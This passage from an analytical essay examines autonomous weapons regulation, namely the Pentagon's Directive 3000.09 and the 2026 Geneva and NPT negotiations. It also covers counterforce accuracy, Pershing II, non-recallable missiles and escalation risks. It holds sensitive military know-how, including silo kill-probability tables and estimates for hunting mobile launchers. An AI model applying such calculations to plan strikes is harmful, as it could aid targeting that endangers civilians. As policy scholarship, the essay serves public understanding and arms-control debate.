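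The second legal argument for keeping a human in control is about responsibility. Chierici warns of an accountability gap when a commander didn't intend the particular outcome and the machine can't intend anything. That is a real difficulty when prosecutors have to prove intent, but an officer still chose the weapon, the area and the time, and a court can ask whether those choices were reckless.

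### Who picked the target?

US policy depends more on who selected the weapon's target than on whether anyone can stop the weapon. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Because the directive is department policy and not a statute, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

The 2023 version calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. With a semi-autonomous system, an operator picks the target, or a particular group of targets, and the weapon is meant to attack nothing else. Even a lock-on-after-launch missile counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely its seeker will find only the selected targets.

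A Ukrainian drone following a truck that its pilot marked is semi-autonomous by this test, even after the link is lost. The Swedish drone would be autonomous, since it selected the engineering vehicle itself. A Brimstone in radar mode falls somewhere between them, because the same software can be used in two ways. If the crew has identified a particular column of tanks, the missile selects a target within a group that a person chose. If the crew knows only that there may be tanks in a valley, the missile itself seems to do the selecting.

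The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review each weapon before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships. The directive also requires systems to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and explained that the phrase doesn't mean manual control of the weapon. Judgment exercised before launch can be enough. Under the directive, autonomous and semi-autonomous systems should also complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else end it or seek further input.

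The directive's distinction between targets selected by people and targets selected by the weapon is reasonable, because a person who has picked a specific object can know a good deal about it. But the distinction does not address much of the danger. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab flew to a place that people had selected, so the directive does not count them as autonomous weapons.

### "Control and human judgement"

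Governments have discussed similar distinctions in Geneva for more than ten years under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a result. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted a "set of elements", the possible contents of a future agreement.

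The group started from a description of the weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of that December, describes them as able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention. By the end, the description depended on whether a system "is capable of" doing this, whatever its designers intended. In the United Nations transcript of the last session before adoption, the chair understood an exception for a "specific group of targets" to cover a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a formation they have identified. If people name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon falls under the description. This distinction is close to the one in the American directive, and it would place the Swedish drone among the regulated weapons.

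The experts agreed on their text on the night of 4 September 2026, after the chair proposed stopping the clock so they could continue past the deadline. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* called the non-binding document a significant step, but quoted Nicole van Rooijen, head of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, who said it had been "substantially diluted in the last hours". The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), so outsiders first learned about the changes from people who had been in the room.

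The dispute was partly about how people should exercise control in practice. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), not to lose the detail in paragraph 36 of the draft, which set out specific measures for human judgement and control. The following week, at a preparatory meeting for the convention's November conference, Panama regretted that the report lacked some of the practical guidance on applying these measures. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that important paragraphs were gone. Both statements are in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Reuters reported that Washington had sought flexibility in areas including human judgement.

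The wording also seems to have changed. In March the draft referred to "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). In September, American and Turkish diplomats spoke of "control and human judgment". The change may only reflect a drafting preference. But in the later phrase "human" describes only the judgment, so a government could argue that a machine may supply the control.

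Turkey stated for the record before the adoption that the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that the weapon may perform autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised. Italy's delegate described human judgement and control as something people exercise "directly or indirectly". On these interpretations, the new text would let people exercise control before launch and would not require anyone to be able to stop an individual missile.

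France was more positive and said that the report reaffirms human control over autonomous systems. That can also be true, since diplomats often reach consensus by choosing wording that each side can interpret as supporting its position.

### What each side wants

Red Cross official Cordula Droege said the aim is a treaty with red lines, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. The organisation isn't asking for a ban on all weapons that select their own targets. Its August paper proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and allowing others to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

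The second proposal directly addresses strikes that nobody can stop. A bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target at launch but an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon arrives. A tank remains military throughout, so being unable to cancel the strike matters less. The weapon could still misidentify its target, and the rule wouldn't protect a family walking past the tank. But fewer relevant facts could change during the flight, and officers could apply the rule without predicting what the software will do.

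Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the March talks, the coalition argued that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control, and that users need to understand how a system works. A treaty would have to settle whether "meaningful" control must include the ability to abort a strike.

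The United States sought flexibility in the text and later praised the text's treatment of the "human element" as tremendous progress. It wants several more years of expert work on how existing law applies and on when states should review modified weapons. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. This would help if governments described real cases in which people confirmed or stopped strikes, but nothing would oblige them to.

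Russia sees no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions. It told the September meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. A state could then satisfy the principle with whatever arrangement it already had. Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce harm, but gave no figures that would let anyone check this.

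China's position has been less clear. In 2021 it said it did not oppose legally binding measures once states had agreed on definitions, according to The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021). The group now has a provisionally agreed description, but in September 2026 China said only that it supported developing rules and a mandate acceptable to all. A Chinese working paper from 2022 is more specific. It lists five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous system, one of which is that it cannot be stopped once started. But a weapon must have all five, including indiscriminate effects and the ability to evolve by itself, so few real weapons would qualify, and a missile would not be unacceptable merely because no one could stop it.

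### Two more years

By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 are just over half of the parties, but a single objection can block negotiations. Before the Seventh Review Conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules.

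The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker outcome. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States, and advocacy groups accused Russia in particular of obstruction. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

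The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from October in which 163 states called for negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more hopeful. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports her saying that a binding instrument was still possible because the experts can also recommend what legal form their text should take, including a new protocol. On the current description, any such protocol would cover weapons that select their own targets, so a missile that flies to coordinates a person entered would remain under the older rules, even if nobody can call it back.

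## Would more accurate missiles make a nuclear first strike more tempting?

Most nuclear missiles fly to coordinates that people chose beforehand, so the rules under discussion in Geneva would hardly affect them. But if a country's missiles are accurate enough to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they can be launched, its leaders may be more tempted to strike first in a crisis. The rival may then take dangerous steps to protect its weapons.

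### How a smaller miss could lead to a first strike

A country deters a nuclear attack if enough of its own weapons would survive to devastate the attacker in return. This is the core of deterrence theory, as Press (2023) explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*. Strategists call an attack on those weapons a counterforce attack. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center brief by Press and his fellow political scientist Keir Lieber, lists three defences against it. A country can harden its weapons by putting them in concrete silos, hide them, or have a lot of them.

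Greater accuracy weakens the first defence. A silo can survive all but a very close nuclear explosion, so an attacker has to land a warhead within some radius R of the silo. Washburn's formula gives the chance of doing so. The table assumes that R is 200 metres, every missile works and the misses are independent.

| CEP | One warhead destroys the silo | At least one of two does | Silos left out of 200, after two warheads each |
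|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 16% | 29% | 141 |
| 200 m | 50% | 75% | 50 |
| 100 m | 94% | 99.6% | about 1 |
| 50 m | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0 |

If every attacking missile works, halving the CEP from 200 metres to 100 cuts the number of targeted missiles that survive from 50 to about one. Halving it again makes almost no difference, because by then malfunctions matter more than misses. If one attacking missile in ten fails, about five targeted missiles survive at a CEP of 100 metres, and two would survive even if every working warhead landed exactly on its target.

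Five surviving missiles could still destroy five cities, so few leaders would launch such an attack out of the blue. The temptation is greatest for a leader who already believes the enemy is about to fire and would rather face five missiles than 200. The enemy can foresee this and may move its missiles onto trucks or submarines, build more of them, or prepare to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. Launching on warning protects the missiles, but a false alarm could then start a war. Press adds that fear of a disarming strike breeds mistrust and keeps forces on alert, even if nobody is planning one. In *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike*, Rethink Priorities likewise expects a nuclear exchange to become more likely if the ability to retaliate becomes less secure.

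This argument doesn't depend on where the accuracy comes from. Nobody has ever steered a long-range ballistic missile by hand, and most of the American gains in accuracy came from better navigation instruments.

### From 9% to 90%

The best-known version of the argument is Lieber and Press's *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). According to their brief, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance today. If the warhead's destructive radius had stayed the same, that change would have required reducing the CEP to about a fifth of its 1985 value. They conclude that a plausible attack could now eliminate even 200 hardened silos.

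Press gives two warheads from the land-based Minuteman III a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985, when the CEP was 183 metres, and about a 96% chance today, when it is 120 metres. The two percentages are consistent. If no missile malfunctions, 79% implies a destruction radius of about 194 metres, and the formula then gives 97% at a CEP of 120 metres.

Press also writes that recent upgrades have reduced the miss distance of American ballistic missiles to approximately 60 metres, but he explains in a footnote that the upgrade was a new fuze. The fuze adjusts the height at which the warhead explodes, which makes the missile about as effective as a 40% improvement in accuracy would, but it doesn't make the warheads land any closer to their targets.

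Press also argues that accuracy lets an attacker send three or more warheads at one silo. Planners used to stop at two, because one nuclear explosion can destroy or deflect the next warhead to arrive. This is a problem when a warhead explodes close to the silo without destroying it, which happens less often as missiles become more accurate. A missile that malfunctions on the way causes no such explosion, so it doesn't interfere with the warheads that follow.

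All these percentages come from unclassified models, since nobody has ever attacked a missile silo with a nuclear weapon. The models are simple, and there is little room to dispute their results for silos. It is harder to estimate how many of an opponent's weapons will be in silos at known coordinates when the warheads arrive.

Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. Acton, in *Optimal Deterrence*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the growing dangers of escalation, a new arms race and proliferation partly to the American strategy of targeting opponents' nuclear forces. They disagree about whether restraint would achieve anything. Lieber and Press think an arms race is nearly inevitable because the United States will build better sensors and precision weapons for conventional war anyway. That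 may be true of the sensors, but the United States can still choose how many nuclear warheads to aim at silos, and an opponent can respond to that choice.

### Pershing II

The best historical case of a machine guiding a nuclear missile in its last phase is Pershing II, a ballistic missile that the US Army deployed in West Germany from 1983. Shearer (1980), an Army officer working on the project, explains in *Development of Pershing II* that the missile kept its guidance equipment to the end of its flight. Its predecessor, Pershing Ia, left that equipment behind on the last rocket stage, and the warhead section fell to the target without further correction.

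In the final part of its flight, Pershing II used scene matching like the Tomahawk's, but with a radar in the nose instead of a camera. Small vanes corrected its path, and the missile repeated the matching and correction several times on the way down. No person took part, although nobody had steered Pershing Ia during its descent either.

CSIS's *Pershing 2* cites an Army manual that gives Pershing II a CEP of 30 metres. The usual figure for the older missile is about 400 metres, but CSIS's *Pershing 1* gives 150, so accuracy improved either about thirteenfold or fivefold. The older missile also carried a warhead of up to 400 kilotons, compared with 5 to 80 for Pershing II. A warhead's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so a warhead with an eighth of the power has half the radius. The next table assumes a radius of 200 metres for the 400-kiloton warhead against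 a silo or a similarly strong bunker.

| Missile and warhead | CEP | Destruction radius | Chance of destroying the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing Ia, 400 kilotons | 400 m | 200 m | 16% |
| Pershing Ia, 400 kilotons | 150 m | 200 m | 71% |
| Pershing II, 80 kilotons | 30 m | 117 m | nearly 100% |
| Pershing II, 5 kilotons | 30 m | 46 m | 81% |

Whichever figure for the older missile is right, Pershing II could do more with a warhead one-eightieth as powerful.

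The Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, complained that NATO's new medium-range missiles would create "a qualitatively new military strategic situation". The passage that CSIS quotes mentions the balance of forces but not accuracy. *Pershing II Weapon System*, an online reference article, reports that other Warsaw Pact sources credited the Pershing II with an accuracy of 30 metres, a range of 2,500 kilometres and a warhead that could penetrate the earth. A missile like that could have reached Moscow from West Germany and destroyed a command bunker there, perhaps with the leadership inside. The Pershing II's actual range was about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

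A strike on the leadership was also the only kind of disarming attack for which Pershing II made much sense. NATO had authorised 108 of the missiles, while the Soviet Union had well over a thousand missile silos, so even perfect accuracy would have left most of the silos untouched. But a few missiles might have been enough to kill the people who could order a launch.

### Was it the accuracy or the speed?

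Pershing II was fast as well as accurate. It would have taken about 10 minutes to fly 1,700 kilometres, according to a simple estimate that ignores the curve of the earth, compared with 20 to 40 minutes for intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. Two other American weapons of the time each had only one of these advantages. The ground-launched cruise missile, which NATO deployed alongside Pershing II, was accurate but would have needed nearly two hours to fly that far. A ballistic missile fired from a submarine close to the Soviet coast would have arrived quickly, but in 1985 its warhead had only that 9% chance against a silo.

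A fast missile threatens bombers on a runway and leaders in their offices even if it is inaccurate. An accurate one also threatens silos and bunkers, but if it is slow, the missile in the silo may have been launched before the warhead arrives, and the people in the bunker would have extra time to get out or order retaliation. The fear of a sudden strike on the Soviet leadership therefore depended on both speed and accuracy. A slower Pershing II, or a fast one with a CEP of 400 metres, would have been much less frightening.

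The INF Treaty of 1987 doesn't separate the effects of speed and accuracy, because it banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, however fast or accurate they were. The last Pershing II was destroyed in 1991. Mentzer, in *Test and Evaluation of Land-Mobile Missile Systems*, credits Pershing II and the slow cruise missile with getting the Soviet Union to negotiate. If he is right, accurate missiles led to disarmament in this case, but his own laboratory had helped to test these weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 probably mattered too.

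Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that if Russia attacked American silos with hypersonic gliders from one of its missile bases, the gliders would arrive only 3 minutes sooner than ordinary warheads. But because gliders fly lower, American radar would detect them 9 minutes later. After radar confirmation, the president would have 2 minutes to decide whether to launch instead of 14.

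That loss of 12 minutes has nothing to do with accuracy. Fetter and Sankaran think it shouldn't increase the incentive to strike first, because satellites would still detect the launch and the hot glider, and Russia would need hundreds of gliders to threaten the 400 American silos. They suggest the United States could accept confirmation from a second satellite system instead of radar. That would restore some of the lost time, but both warnings would then depend on infrared sensors in space.

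### Launchers that move

Countries that no longer trust their silos can put missiles on trucks. A more accurate missile doesn't help against a launcher that has moved, so the attacker has to find it first. This is the main point of Fetter and Sankaran's reply to the counterforce argument.

Satellite cameras can see the ground only in daylight and reasonably clear weather, about 30% of the time on average. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and individual ones have become much cheaper. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied military radar satellites that would have cost about $1 billion per additional satellite. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small ones for $5–10 million each. But each small satellite can survey only about a hundredth as much ground, so matching the coverage of one large satellite would take 100 small ones and cost $0.5–1 billion. The main gain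 is that many satellites can revisit a place more often.

The attacker must then tell launchers from other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that software with a false-alarm rate of only 0.01% could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies roughly a million other vehicles per launcher, which is plausible for a search of a whole country but not of a remote forest. Much of the machine-learning research they cite is several years old, and recognition software has improved since, but even better software can't pick out a launcher by its appearance if it looks identical to other vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked from the outside like an ordinary articulated lorry.

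Press answers part of this well. He objects that sceptics test each sensor separately, whereas the United States hunted Soviet submarines with several kinds of sensor at once and spent years learning the submarines' habits. Watching a garrison gate is much easier than searching a country. Radio signals, ground sensors and known routes could all narrow the search, which would make false alarms much less of a problem.

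Even a launcher that the attacker has found can move while the missile is in flight. At 40 kilometres per hour it covers 20 kilometres in half an hour. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that destroying it would take up to a dozen nuclear warheads if it had to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it could use other roads or leave them. Destroying 100 launchers at 36 warheads each would take 3,600 warheads, more than twice the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States.

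Sending the missile updated positions would reduce that number, but the United States doesn't let its nuclear missiles receive information after launch because it fears an enemy could interfere. Press quotes an expert who wished that America's enemies would let theirs do so, because "we'd be in there in a minute".

Automatic terminal guidance could change the nuclear balance if missiles could search for mobile launchers themselves, but the figures for hypersonic seekers suggest that most missiles would still need updates in flight on the launcher's position. With a seeker range of 30 kilometres, the missile recognises its target only about 12 seconds before impact. Turning at 5 g, it can then shift its impact point by about 3,500 metres, which a launcher driving at 40 kilometres per hour covers in about 5 minutes. The attacker would therefore need to know where the launcher was within the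 last 5 minutes before impact, and most flights take longer than that. A slow drone could search for longer, but it would take longer to arrive and be easier to shoot down.

### Conventional weapons against nuclear ones

Much of the recent concern is about destroying nuclear forces with conventional weapons. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, an essay in a Yale journal, argues that these weapons now have the range, accuracy and lethality to threaten hardened silos, and that modern systems can detect road-mobile launchers. A detected launcher is still hard to hit, for the reasons above. But if a weapon does reach it, a truck-mounted launcher is far easier to destroy than a silo, and a small conventional warhead would probably be enough.

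In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack long-range bombers at several air bases. Some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons. The attack showed that cheap conventional weapons can destroy part of a nuclear force, but it provides little evidence about finding mobile launchers, because the bombers were parked in the open at known locations. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

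Press concludes that nuclear cuts can favor a country with conventional missiles that can destroy silos, which is awkward for arms control. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If both cut to 100 missiles, neither can disarm the other, because each would need 200 warheads. But if one of them also has 500 of these conventional missiles, the cut makes its position much stronger, because it goes from having one for every two enemy silos to having five for each.

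The 2005 article *Counterforce Revisited* concluded that American conventional weapons could destroy most of the targets that nuclear weapons could. Its abstract makes an exception for moderately deep, precisely located targets, which only nuclear weapons can destroy. Conventional weapons may fail to destroy the deeper bunkers even if they land very close.

### What stays hidden at sea

Submarines are the strongest reply to the counterforce argument, at least for the United States. One surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads, so destroying every silo would not prevent devastating retaliation. In *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that the original article gives no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are vulnerable. This exchange of letters also includes a response from Lieber and Press.

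Fetter and Sankaran illustrate how hard it would be to find American submarines, which can reach targets in Russia from nearly 300 million square kilometres of ocean. Even with a future sensor sensitive enough to detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, covering that area continuously would take millions of floating platforms. Scanning it once a day would take 10,000 drones in constant flight.

Press points out that at times during the Cold War the United States tracked every Soviet submarine on patrol, and that the Soviet Union often didn't know how vulnerable its submarines were. He doesn't claim that the oceans are becoming transparent. A country can use published missile accuracies to estimate how likely its silos are to survive an attack, but it may get no sign that an enemy has found its submarines.

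The argument therefore applies to some countries more than others. An American or a well-run British submarine is probably safe for now, while a Chinese one that has to pass through the narrow Luzon Strait gives a hunter a much smaller area to watch. A country with a few land-based missiles and no submarine at sea has the most to fear from more accurate missiles. Lieber and Press accept much of this. They write in their brief that the most powerful countries should still be able to protect their weapons and that weaker ones will struggle to.

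In peacetime, most mobile launchers sit in their garrisons and many submarines are in port. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the newsletter writer pimpale argues that a surprise attack in peacetime would therefore require finding only a few submarines and hitting everything else before the other side could fire. Dispersing the launchers early in a crisis protects them, but Fetter and Sankaran note that an enemy who sees the preparations may feel it has to strike before the launchers leave.

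### Smaller warheads, fewer deaths

Accuracy can also make a nuclear attack less destructive. Shearer lists this among the advantages of Pershing II, citing warheads small enough "to significantly reduce civilian casualties". Replacing a 400-kiloton warhead with a 5-kiloton one reduces the radius of blast damage by a factor of about 4.3 and the area by a factor of about 19. Press adds that an accurate warhead can destroy a hard target by exploding in the air, which produces little or no fallout, whereas a less accurate one would have to explode on the ground.

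These benefits would be real if a war happened anyway, but a leader may be more willing to order an attack that kills fewer people. Press says that conventional strikes could lower inhibitions in this way. If smaller warheads cut the deaths from a first strike by 90%, the expected number of deaths from first strikes would rise only if the warheads made an attack more than ten times as likely. But if the enemy's retaliation would kill far more people than the first strike, even a small increase in the chance of war can outweigh the lives the smaller warheads save.

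*The New Era of Nuclear Weapons*, also by Lieber and Press, says that Russia, China and Pakistan are all within reach of the same accuracy. American planners may welcome weapons that spare civilians, but find them less welcome when an opponent has them.

### When nobody has tested the claim

An opponent has to respond to what it believes about a missile, and it may form that belief long before there is evidence. In 1979, NATO decided to deploy Pershing II. In March 1981, the missile's most critical testing was still to come, according to GAO's *Most Critical Testing Still Lies Ahead for Missiles in Theater Nuclear Modernization* (1981), which also found that the Army planned to start producing the missile while still developing it.

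Warsaw Pact sources attributed three qualities to Pershing II, but only the accuracy matches the missile that the Army deployed. The sources overstated its range, and CSIS lists no earth-penetrating warhead. But Shearer had described such a warhead in an Army magazine in 1980 and called Pershing II the only Western system able to deliver it, so Soviet analysts could have read about it there.

American analysts made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. According to Russian sources, flight tests of one modernised Soviet missile showed a CEP of about 400 metres, making it much less accurate than the Americans estimated at the time. If a warhead can destroy a silo within 200 metres, a CEP of 400 metres gives it a 16% chance of doing so, but an analyst who believed the CEP was 200 metres would put the chance at 50%. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American politicians used such fears to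 argue for new missiles of their own.

The Chinese navigation paper behind the 2021 headlines could have the same effect. Suppose a rival treated its simulated errors as the CEP of a nuclear-armed glider that could destroy a silo from 200 metres away. The chance of destroying the silo would rise from 0.3% at a CEP of 3,000 metres, or 27% at 300 metres, to nearly 100% at 30 metres. Nuclear planners therefore have more reason to worry about the claim than people considering conventional strikes on single buildings, although the evidence in both cases is the same simulation.

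An untested claim of missile accuracy is more likely to lead to extra missiles and shorter reaction times than to a deliberate first strike. An attacker who wrongly believes the claim will suffer retaliation, and Fetter and Sankaran stress that a counterforce attack has to work the first time. The enemy may also save its best decoys and disguises for a real war, so the attacker can't rehearse against them. The defender has good reason to act before the claim is proven, because it may lose its whole arsenal by wrongly ignoring it.

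## Does a missile that cannot be recalled make escalation more likely?

In a nuclear launch, a leader decides whether to attack, and the guidance system directs the missile to its target. These two functions have been separate in long-range ballistic missiles since the 1950s, though people who worry about machines starting a nuclear war often confuse them. A person orders the launch, and after that nobody steers the missile or, as far as is publicly known, can call it back. The risk of escalation therefore depends less on who steers than on how much decision-making is automated in the missile and whether anyone can stop it.

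### Why nuclear missiles have no off switch

Recall is technically possible. Missiles on test flights carry a radio-controlled destruct system so that safety officers can blow up one that strays, but the United States does not fit these systems to the missiles it keeps ready for war. Bombers can turn around, and during the Cold War, American crews on alert flew towards the Soviet Union and went home from a set point unless ordered to continue.

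The main objection to an abort link is that an enemy might use it. A stolen code could destroy a whole retaliatory force in flight, whereas the link would normally stop one missile, or a few, launched by mistake. A president who merely suspected that the code had leaked could no longer count on retaliating, and might feel pressure to build more missiles or fire them sooner. Officers also worry that a faulty receiver would destroy a good missile. Critics of recall add that leaders might launch more readily if they thought they could change their minds.

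In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel argued in the journal *Science & Global Security* for fitting destruct systems to operational nuclear missiles as a defence against accidental and unauthorised launches. Engineers could give each missile its own code and have the receiver listen for only a few minutes. These measures would limit the damage from one stolen code, though not from theft of the whole list. The short listening period would also limit when a missile could be destroyed. The rocket motors of an intercontinental missile burn for roughly three to five minutes of a half-hour flight, and once the upper stage has released its warheads, each warhead would need its own receiver.

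### What governments have promised

Every nuclear-armed state recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has made some promise of human control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording of these promises and gives the Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop", which requires an operator to select the specific target and authorise the attack. A Minuteman III meets this definition even though no human guides it in flight.

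In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop at every critical step in "informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. "Terminate" is best read as a decision to stop using more weapons rather than to recall missiles, because the United States had no ballistic missile it could recall. The Trump administration repeated the pledge in May 2026 and added "in all cases".

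| Statement | What people are to control | Does it reach a missile in flight? |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Only if "executing" includes steering |
| Britain, 2022 | Its nuclear weapons, politically, "at all times" | Literally perhaps, but not in practice |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
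| China's white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | Perhaps |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | No |
| Early drafts at the NPT conference, 2026 | Nuclear weapons at all times | Literally yes |

If the broadest phrases covered guidance, the governments that use them would already be violating their commitments with every ballistic missile they own. China says its purpose is to prevent "unauthorized actions", which suggests a concern with the launch order. The American wording is broader than the Biden–Xi statement in a different way, because it includes "informing" and so covers the warning and advice a president receives. A machine's error there could matter much more than one in the last seconds of a missile's flight.

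On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that demands human control and oversight of the systems through which leaders command nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to declare that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It does not mention missile guidance. The General Assembly's voting record shows 118 states in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining, close to the 115–8–44 vote in committee that autumn.

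RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists France among the opponents in committee, even though the resolution's preamble notes France's own pledge. A broader resolution on military AI passed the same day by 167 to 5, with the United States and Russia again voting against.

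One simple explanation for these votes is that nuclear-armed states will state the principle in their own words but won't accept a demand that others drafted and may later try to enforce. The votes don't show that any government wants a machine to order a launch.

### Four weeks in New York

The same thing happened at the NPT review conference in April and May 2026. The first draft of the final document called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, but several wanted the draft to mention decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. That addition would have emphasized the launch order, which most delegations seem to have seen as the source of danger. Cambodia, for instance, said that no state could delegate the decision to an automated system.

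The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* records that by the second week of May the draft also named artificial intelligence as a risk. A later version still called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". On 21 May, the conference president removed the phrase. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, found in its place only a general mention of discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies.

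Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, report that Russia objected to the reference as unnecessary. They conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility open as a bargaining chip. That may be right, but they name only Russia as objecting, and Russia's own report to the conference claimed that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. Keeping the reference would have made no legal difference, because the conference ended without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the failure mainly to a paragraph about Iran.

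India told the General Assembly's disarmament debate in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In December, 75 states made a similar call at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu-language report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

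Outsiders can't easily check any of these promises. A SIPRI survey by Lora Saalman found that China and India have released little official information on their nuclear command systems, while the United States has historically published a lot (summarised in EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks*, 2026). Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, sees a more gradual problem as AI enters areas such as early warning and reconnaissance, and said it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (ETV Bharat, *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI*, 2026).

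### Hitting a nuclear force by mistake

A conventional missile can cause a nuclear crisis too, and the pledges don't cover conventional missiles. In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Chernavskikh and Palayer made the same point about military AI in general, arguing that software far from any nuclear command post can still affect the risk of nuclear escalation.

James Acton described the underlying problem in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Some satellites, radars and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker might destroy an early-warning radar only to help its conventional missiles get through, but the defender would lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack and may think one is coming. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might consider nuclear retaliation for a non-nuclear attack on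 its nuclear forces or their command and warning systems.

Acton's argument applies even without autonomous weapons, because a general can deliberately target the radar without realising how the strike will look to the other side. But a missile that chooses among targets adds another way to make this mistake, because it may strike something no commander would have approved.

Suppose an army sends 20 missiles into an area where one mobile launcher in ten carries a nuclear weapon, and each missile attacks a launcher at random. The chance that at least one hits a nuclear launcher is:

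1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If commanders instead assign each missile a launcher they believe is conventional, and are wrong 2% of the time, the chance falls sharply to 33%, which is still alarming. The figures are invented, but they show how a small error rate can add up to a large risk over a whole campaign.

A person watching the seeker's picture might not help much here. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and its launcher may look the same with either. A human and a recognition program could both identify the launcher correctly but fail to identify the warhead. The human might know from other sources that, for example, the brigade has a nuclear role, but planners can use that information before launch to exclude whole areas from attack.

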